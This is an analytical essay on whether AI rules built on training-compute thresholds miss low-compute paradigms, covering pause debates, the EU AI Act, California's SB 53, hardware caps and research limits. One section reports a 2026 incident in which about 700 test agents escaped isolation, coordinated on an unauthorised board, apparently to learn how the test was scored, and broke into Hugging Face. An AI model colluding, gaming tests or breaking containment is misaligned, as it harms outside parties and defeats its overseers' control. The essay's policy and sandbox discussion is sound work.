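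akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the signatory list on 28 July, when 70 of the first 1,134 signatories had left public comments. thezvi quotes statements by eight signatories, and none of them brings up small-scale research or new paradigms. The nearest is from Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wishes they were harder. Better training methods are what a low-compute paradigm would consist of, and a limit on chips does little to stop people from finding them. But the signatories all work for leading AI companies, so it is natural that they wrote about their own work. Nobody asked the university researchers who worry Byrnes.

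The letter also doesn't fit Byrnes's picture of a campaign against LLMs that developers of rival methods could exploit. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. A start-up with an alternative to LLMs would gain little by telling the people behind the letter that it dislikes LLMs.

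### The intrusion at Hugging Face

People also watch large models because of what the models have done. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking skill. METR investigated and reported its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

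thezvi writes that before this incident he would have called it premature to force AI companies to slow down, but afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix severe problems with its models. He quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who took the incident as a sign that people don't fully control their AI systems.

The attention to LLM agents is hard to call misplaced. Agents from a leading company attacked a real company, and nobody has reported anything comparable from a brain-like system. A safety researcher who spent the following month on LLM agents was responding to the best evidence available.

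However, researchers who choose problems in response to incidents will always study the current paradigm, because only existing systems can cause incidents. That is fine if new kinds of AI cause small accidents before large ones. Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive result and ASI, and possibly no gap, so there might be no small accident to learn from. If Greenblatt is right that early versions will be inefficient and useful for a while, small accidents are much more likely to come first.

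The July incident happened because the measures that should have isolated the agents during a test failed, not because of the size of the training run. Someone who looked only at how much compute OpenAI used for training would have missed the problem. Running 1,200 capable agents at once takes more hardware than a hobbyist would have, but a single agent can also break into a computer.

### Whether a pause breeds false security

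Some people go further and argue that limiting large training runs would be harmful because the public would think the danger had passed. They made this argument in the comments on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post that defends a pause on large runs. The "overhang" is the better chips and algorithms that would build up during a pause and might cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

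One commenter was more than 90 percent sure that LLMs were reaching a plateau. He saw three possible sources of danger: a much better architecture, a very large training run with the current architecture, and much better hardware. He thought the large run got the most attention even though it mattered least. A pause on such runs, he argued, could give people a false sense of security while someone developed a different architecture that needed far less training and was far more dangerous. He also thought a pause would stop researchers from learning about alignment from larger models, and would damage the credibility of AI safety if the runs turned out to be harmless.

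Another participant replied that "don't do this good thing, because people might let their guard down" is an argument against almost any precaution, including seat belts, so anyone who uses it has to explain why it applies to this case but not to others. He added that if LLMs really are reaching a plateau, it is unclear why researchers would learn anything from much larger ones that they can't learn from today's.

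The commenter replied that he didn't think the pause was a good thing. He compared it to a fire safety expert recommending a smoke alarm for the toilet but not for the kitchen. So the two were mostly disagreeing about whether large LLMs are dangerous rather than about false security.

If large LLMs carry a real risk, the reply is convincing. If a pause lowered the chance of a catastrophe from LLMs by two percentage points, complacency would have to raise the chance of a catastrophe from some other kind of AI by two points to cancel out the benefit. That could only happen if people would otherwise have been taking precautions against that other kind, and by Byrnes's account hardly anyone is. But for someone who is 90 percent sure that LLMs are harmless, the benefit of a pause shrinks to a fraction of a point, and even a little complacency would outweigh it.

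Nobody has measured whether a pause in large training runs would make people complacent about other AI risks. The 2023 letter calling for a pause didn't test this, because the companies didn't pause. The letter did lead to more discussion of slowing AI down, including the essays in *Debate series*, which is a sign of concern rather than complacency.

A more serious worry is that a pause could redirect research. One participant in the thread pointed out that if only the largest runs stopped, the leading companies would lose their advantage, and newcomers would have more reason to enter the field and try approaches that the pause didn't cover. Another thought LLMs were an unusually safe route to AGI, because they follow instructions and people can read much of their reasoning. He thought a pause might therefore make the first AGI harder to align. But it might also lead developers to put more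 effort into building useful systems around existing models, which he considered the best chance for alignment.

The participant who had rejected the false-security argument was also sceptical of redirection. He doubted that the big companies' research was so inefficient that a government could accidentally push them onto a much better path. The post argues that a pause would slow research on every approach by reducing investment in AI and the number of people who enter the field. A critic replied that this would happen only if the pause lasted at least five years and people around the world expected it to continue.

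The doubt about the companies is reasonable, but a limit could redirect research even if they haven't made a mistake, because it would change which methods are worth developing, as Barnett suggests of compute caps. The worry is therefore more convincing for a long or permanent limit than for a six-month one.

### When attention is a fixed budget

The claim that large training runs draw attention away from methods that need little computing power assumes that some of the time spent on large runs would otherwise go to those methods. This is clearly true for one person in one year, since a researcher who spends the year testing LLM agents can't spend it studying the cortex. A legislature, similarly, may pass only one major AI law in a decade.

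Over a longer period, concern about large models has increased total attention to AI risk. Byrnes imagines a campaigner objecting to his argument that people warned about AI in general ten and twenty years ago, and Alan Turing did so decades before that, but hardly anyone listened until campaigners could point to LLMs that the public had seen for itself. Byrnes admits he doesn't really have a reply. If the campaigner is right, less alarm about LLMs would have made the field smaller and probably would not have led to more work on new paradigms.

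*AI pause will likely backfire* adds that the work from that earlier period achieved little. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and sometimes ran toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since said its efforts failed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, began a research programme in 2016 on machines that learn what people want by helping them, and many researchers now see it as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

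This history suggests that preparing for an unknown paradigm tends to be wasted effort, which counts against what Byrnes recommends. But if work done before LLMs was of little use for LLMs, today's work on LLMs may also be of little use for whatever replaces them. Byrnes answers that researchers can already study a working example of the next paradigm, the human brain. That helps only if the next paradigm resembles the brain. If it doesn't, his research may be no more useful than the older theories were for LLMs.

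How much LLM safety work carries over to other kinds of AI depends on the work. Developers test an LLM before releasing it, and the results remain roughly valid because its weights then stay fixed. Byrnes points out that an AI that keeps learning might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later, so the same tests would be much less informative. Using AI to help with alignment research may not carry over either. Byrnes expects that by the time a brain-like AI is good enough to help, inventing ASI will be far easier for it than solving alignment.

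Work on containing AI systems is more likely to remain useful. Byrnes wants people to prepare protocols for testing a new kind of AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, before anyone takes that AI seriously. The Hugging Face investigation shows how agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and then got out. Someone testing a brain-like system could use those lessons however little compute its training took, but a small group would have to know about them and realise early enough that its toy model needed a sandbox.

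## What laws built on training compute catch, and the alternatives

Some laws now single out large training runs. Suppose a firm with thirty employees trains a highly capable general model with 10²² FLOP. The compute would cost about $7,000 at the 2025 price, and ten H100s at peak speed could finish the run in 12 days. Each law's trigger determines what the firm would have to do and when anyone else would learn of the model.

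### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The lower level applies to any such model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties do more to help customers and authors than to prevent a catastrophe.

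The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers a simple indicative criterion for whether their model is general-purpose: it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft threshold was 10²² FLOP, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission raised it because its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP all came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, whom it didn't think the Act should cover.

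The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained with 10²² FLOP, which falls outside the rules because it can't do a wide range of tasks. If it could, the rules would apply despite the low compute. The imaginary firm would therefore have the lower level of duties once it put its model on the market, though it could avoid most of the paperwork by releasing the model as open source.

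The higher level is for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 2026, puts a model in this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities, and the developer has to argue otherwise. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply.

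A company that plans a run above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed that threshold. Companies allocate their compute in advance, so this notice can arrive before training ends. The small firm has no such duty. The Commission explains in a footnote to the guidelines that only compute-based criteria trigger notification until it adds others.

The firm's model would legally have systemic risk as soon as it matched the best models, but in practice the Commission would have to hear about it from customers, the press or its scientific panel, which can send it a formal alert. The Commission could then designate the model. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes this power as a complement to the threshold. The criteria for designation, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, begin with the number of parameters, the training data and the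 amount of compute. A low-compute system might look harmless on all three. A later criterion is more useful for such a system, because the European Commission has explained that a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive.

The Commission can designate a model only if it is on the market. The Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but only if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights. Byrnes expects developers of a low-compute paradigm to work on the next version instead of selling the current one. Such a firm could have an extremely capable system with no obligations to the Commission.

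Another difficulty is that the Commission treats "most advanced models" as a moving standard. A model that can help someone design a pathogen remains just as dangerous when better models appear, but a small developer who reaches that capability two years after the leaders would no longer match the most advanced models.

Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms make this necessary. To cover the firm automatically, the Commission would have to lower the threshold a thousandfold, to about 10²² FLOP, the figure it rejected even for the lower level of duties.

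### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers fewer models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

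Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers models before release, which European law mostly doesn't, but it applies only to the largest companies.

The imaginary firm used a ten-thousandth of the compute in California's definition of a frontier model, so it would have no duties under the law. The law encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. The public can also send reports, but the law counts only incidents involving frontier models as critical safety incidents.

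California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. According to a California Assembly analysis, changes to the bill dropped models below the compute threshold. The legislature also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

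The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can check this. A compute threshold meets both conditions better than a capability test does, so the review will probably change the threshold before it leads to a different kind of rule.

New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers of frontier models, and Illinois's SB 315 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Neither would cover a thirty-person firm with a $7,000 training run. Officials in all three states would learn about the firm's model at the same time as the public.

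### The dispute over thresholds

In 2024 the machine learning researcher Sara Hooker made a well-known case against compute thresholds. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that people are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Small models often outperform larger ones from a few years earlier. She concluded that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk.

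Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year. They agreed that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and that it shouldn't determine on its own what a developer has to do. But they considered it the best available first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and outsiders can verify it. Models selected by this filter would then undergo tests and risk assessments.

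This defence answers only part of Hooker's case. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, testing can clear it with modest effort, but a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. The threshold is therefore a good filter as long as nearly all dangerous models are large, but dangerous models from a low-compute paradigm would fall below it.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo, a researcher at Oxford, argued that nearly every major law on frontier AI assumed that bigger pretraining runs are the main source of new capabilities. He expected this to cause trouble even without a new paradigm. By January 2025, AI companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large runs and were turning to reasoning models. Caputo warned that this shift might allow many more companies to produce frontier models.

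Caputo also doubted that Europe's power to designate models would make up for a weak threshold. The Commission can't evaluate every general model, so in his view regulators were implicitly relying on a short list of leading companies. He thought the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives officials a cutoff. He recommended that governments also monitor data, algorithmic innovation and the compute that models use when they run.

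Later models support part of his argument. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with less compute than the European threshold, so the law doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. The estimate for GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, would put it below California's threshold in the month the state passed its law. Both estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Well-known companies also built these models, using hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the imaginary firm. The models therefore strengthen Hooker's objection, but they aren't yet evidence for Byrnes.

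The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capability. It still calls a compute criterion the most suitable approach "at present" and says it may take benchmarks into account later. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP had not changed by July 2026.

### How restraint through compute could fail

*The Closing Window*, which Peter Barnett of MIRI published in August 2026, is about a much stricter use of thresholds. Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they came to believe it was too dangerous. He bases his analysis on an international agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025. Under it, states would prohibit training runs above a set size and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips, restrict research that undermines the threshold and verify that their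 rivals do the same.

The plan focuses on training because a handful of chips can run a finished model. Deleting a dangerous model isn't a reliable remedy, since no government could prove to another that every copy was gone. Under the agreement, people could keep using existing models as long as none was catastrophically dangerous.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could remove the option of restraint and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Two of them, continued algorithmic progress and new paradigms, would make compute thresholds less effective, and he considers both almost impossible to reverse. Developers might also try to evade the controls.

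Barnett calls a dramatically more efficient paradigm a more speculative danger and discusses it only briefly, with part of that discussion about reasoning models. In Byrnes's scenario, lowering the threshold would not be enough to fix the plan. If the same ten H100s can train a system and run it, governments no longer gain much by concentrating on training. Barnett acknowledges that future developments might blur the distinction between training and running a system.

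He doesn't think anybody can identify the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. His measures include tracking chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated and requiring companies to report what their models can do. He also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres.

Byrnes considers ten H100s practically impossible to track, but if most small groups rented their chips, cloud companies would at least have a record of who used them. That could help in monitoring a low-compute paradigm, though the companies still couldn't easily tell a dangerous experiment from the many harmless jobs of the same size, and customers would lose some privacy.

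### Testing capabilities and regulating companies

A law could apply to any model that passes certain tests, such as finding security flaws or planning the production of a pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This would cover the imaginary firm's model. But somebody has to test each model first. Large companies already test their models before release. If a government required the same of every developer of a general model, thousands of academic and hobby projects would have to run the tests to find the rare dangerous model.

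The tests also come late, since a developer can run them only on a model that exists. If Byrnes is right that two years or less separate an impressive system from ASI, an early version might fail every test and its successor might be beyond anyone's control. Barnett adds that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that scores are hard to translate into levels of risk. Capability tests would therefore be useful alongside a compute threshold mainly for models that developers release or show to customers.

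Governments could instead regulate everything a company does, whatever the size of its training runs. This would cover cases like GPT-5 and the Hugging Face intrusion, where the failure was in how OpenAI isolated its agents. It would also cover the first low-compute system if a leading company built it, as Alexander expects.

A rule that applies only above $500 million in revenue would probably miss SSI, the company that most resembles Byrnes's secretive team, because SSI had raised $7 billion by August 2026 but hadn't released a product. A test based on research spending or money raised would include it. None of these tests would include a group with ten H100s. Lowering the thresholds enough to include such a group would burden start-ups that have nothing to do with dangerous AI, which California's legislators wanted to avoid.

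Whistleblower protection is a less burdensome way to reach small companies. California's law includes reporting channels for employees of frontier developers. A state could open similar channels to anyone who works on general AI, without requiring small firms to file anything. This would help only if an employee recognised the danger, and a firm with three founders may have no employees to report it.

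### Caps on hardware

A cap on unmonitored hardware would not require officials to judge what a model can do. Its effect depends on how much compute the first dangerous system needs. The table assumes peak speed:

| Hardware | Time for 10²² FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gaming card | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 4 gaming cards | 1 year | 1,000 years |
| 1 H100 | 4 months | 320 years |
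| 10 H100s | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 H100s | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 4 months |

To stop anyone from performing 10²² FLOP within a year, a government would have to limit each person to about four gaming graphics cards. It would need to register ordinary computers, but Sastry and colleagues recommend against regulating consumer hardware.

If Greenblatt is right, however, the first working version will need about a thousand times more compute. A group with 100 H100s would then take three years to train it, and a cap at that level would keep the first version inside monitored data centres. The cap might give governments some years to respond before a more efficient version appeared. A hardware cap is much more useful if early versions waste compute, and nobody can know whether they will before they exist.

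### Restricting research

If controlling hardware can't hold AI back, a government might try to restrict research instead. Barnett thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute threshold less effective. He wants these limits to apply only to work that raises general AI capabilities, so that people can still develop safe and useful applications.

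Enforcers might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. According to Barnett, so few people can advance the frontier at present that a government would find it difficult to recruit them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. But researchers could move to a country that doesn't cooperate, and states may refuse to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules for human researchers will lose most of their effect.

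These methods suit research on LLMs better than the work Byrnes worries about. The people who can improve a frontier LLM mostly work for a few companies, but the next paradigm might come from a university group, a hobbyist or a neuroscientist who isn't trying to build AI. Its early versions would look like toys, so an inspector looking for research that raises general capabilities would have little reason to stop the work.

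In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls regulating such researchers "a hell of an ask" and too unlikely to be worth discussing, whether or not it would be a good idea. His political objection seems right for now. A legislature would have to tell thousands of academics not to publish small experiments because one might someday contribute to a system that most experts don't expect.

Limiting only publication would be milder, since researchers could keep working but would have to withhold certain results. But if the law barred a small group from publishing a much better method, larger companies and governments might not find out about it until the group had used it. A duty to report such findings confidentially to an authority would avoid this, provided that the group knew what it had found and trusted the authority to keep it secret.

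A ban that covered toy models and theories of the cortex would also stop some work on making brain-like AI safe, because the two fields study much the same questions.

### Whether limits on large runs breed efficient algorithms

According to the overhang argument, chips and algorithms would keep improving during a limit on large runs, so capability would jump when the limit ended. If performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, for example, the same budget would buy 16 times as much compute after ten years. For the low-compute debate, the more important version is that companies forbidden to build larger models would look for better algorithms instead.

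DeepSeek is some evidence for this. It trained an efficient model while export controls restricted its access to chips, although efficiency would have saved it money anyway. Barnett also suggested in his 2025 study that caps might turn researchers towards methods that work well in small systems.

On the other hand, many improvements in LLMs became valuable only as training runs grew. Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 work out to a 3.5-fold improvement in algorithms a year when measured at the growing scale of training runs, and 1.9-fold when measured at a small fixed scale. Suppose a limit holds training runs to a thousandth of the compute a dangerous LLM would need. Better algorithms would close that gap in five and a half years at the faster rate and eleven years at the slower one. The limit would therefore slow the algorithmic progress that could make it ineffective, unless enough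 researchers switched to small-scale work to make up the difference.

A low-compute paradigm doesn't need large runs to improve, so this brake would hardly affect it. Much would depend on what happened to the chips. A company with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²² FLOP in under two minutes. If a law capped the size of each run but didn't otherwise restrict the company's data centre, it could try more than 800 complete designs of that size a day. Researchers with a great deal of idle hardware and no permission to build a larger LLM would have a strong incentive to do so.

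A limit on training compute would be less likely to draw attention away from low-compute methods if it also covered what large data centres do with their chips. The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set one threshold for training runs, at 10²⁶ operations, and another for data centres. According to Caputo, the second was a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or roughly 100,000 H100s. The order only required reporting, but a similar threshold could lead to inspections of a data centre running thousands of small experiments. MIRI's proposed agreement goes further and would both monitor the chips and restrict research on general capabilities.

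If governments imposed a limit only when AI systems were nearly able to automate AI research, even a small gain in efficiency might give a permitted model that ability. An earlier limit would leave more room for such gains. The overhang argument is therefore a good objection to a late limit that applies only to the size of training runs, but a much weaker objection to a broader limit. It also doesn't show that leaving large runs alone would be safer, because companies that scale up freely also find better algorithms.

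### Preparing safety methods in advance

Technical safety work could help even if nobody found the imaginary firm. If researchers had already worked out how to give a brain-like AI acceptable goals, or how to test one in a secure sandbox, the firm could use the method whatever its model had cost. Funding a few dozen researchers would cost far less than a worldwide chip registry and wouldn't require a new law.

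The firm would still have to choose to use the safety method. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of actors could train ASI once the paradigm is known, and a great deal of risk would remain if some of them ignored the method. Governments could make adoption more likely by publishing standards in advance, or by paying for tools that are easier to use than to do without. They can't do much of either while nobody knows what the paradigm looks like.

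Byrnes hopes that attempts to decode the cortex will keep failing until researchers have a much better plan for making the resulting AI safe. He wants AGI to come later mainly because the technical safety work is far from finished. In his view, a law that delayed the new paradigm by a year would be worth having, but most of its value would depend on whether anyone used the year for that work.
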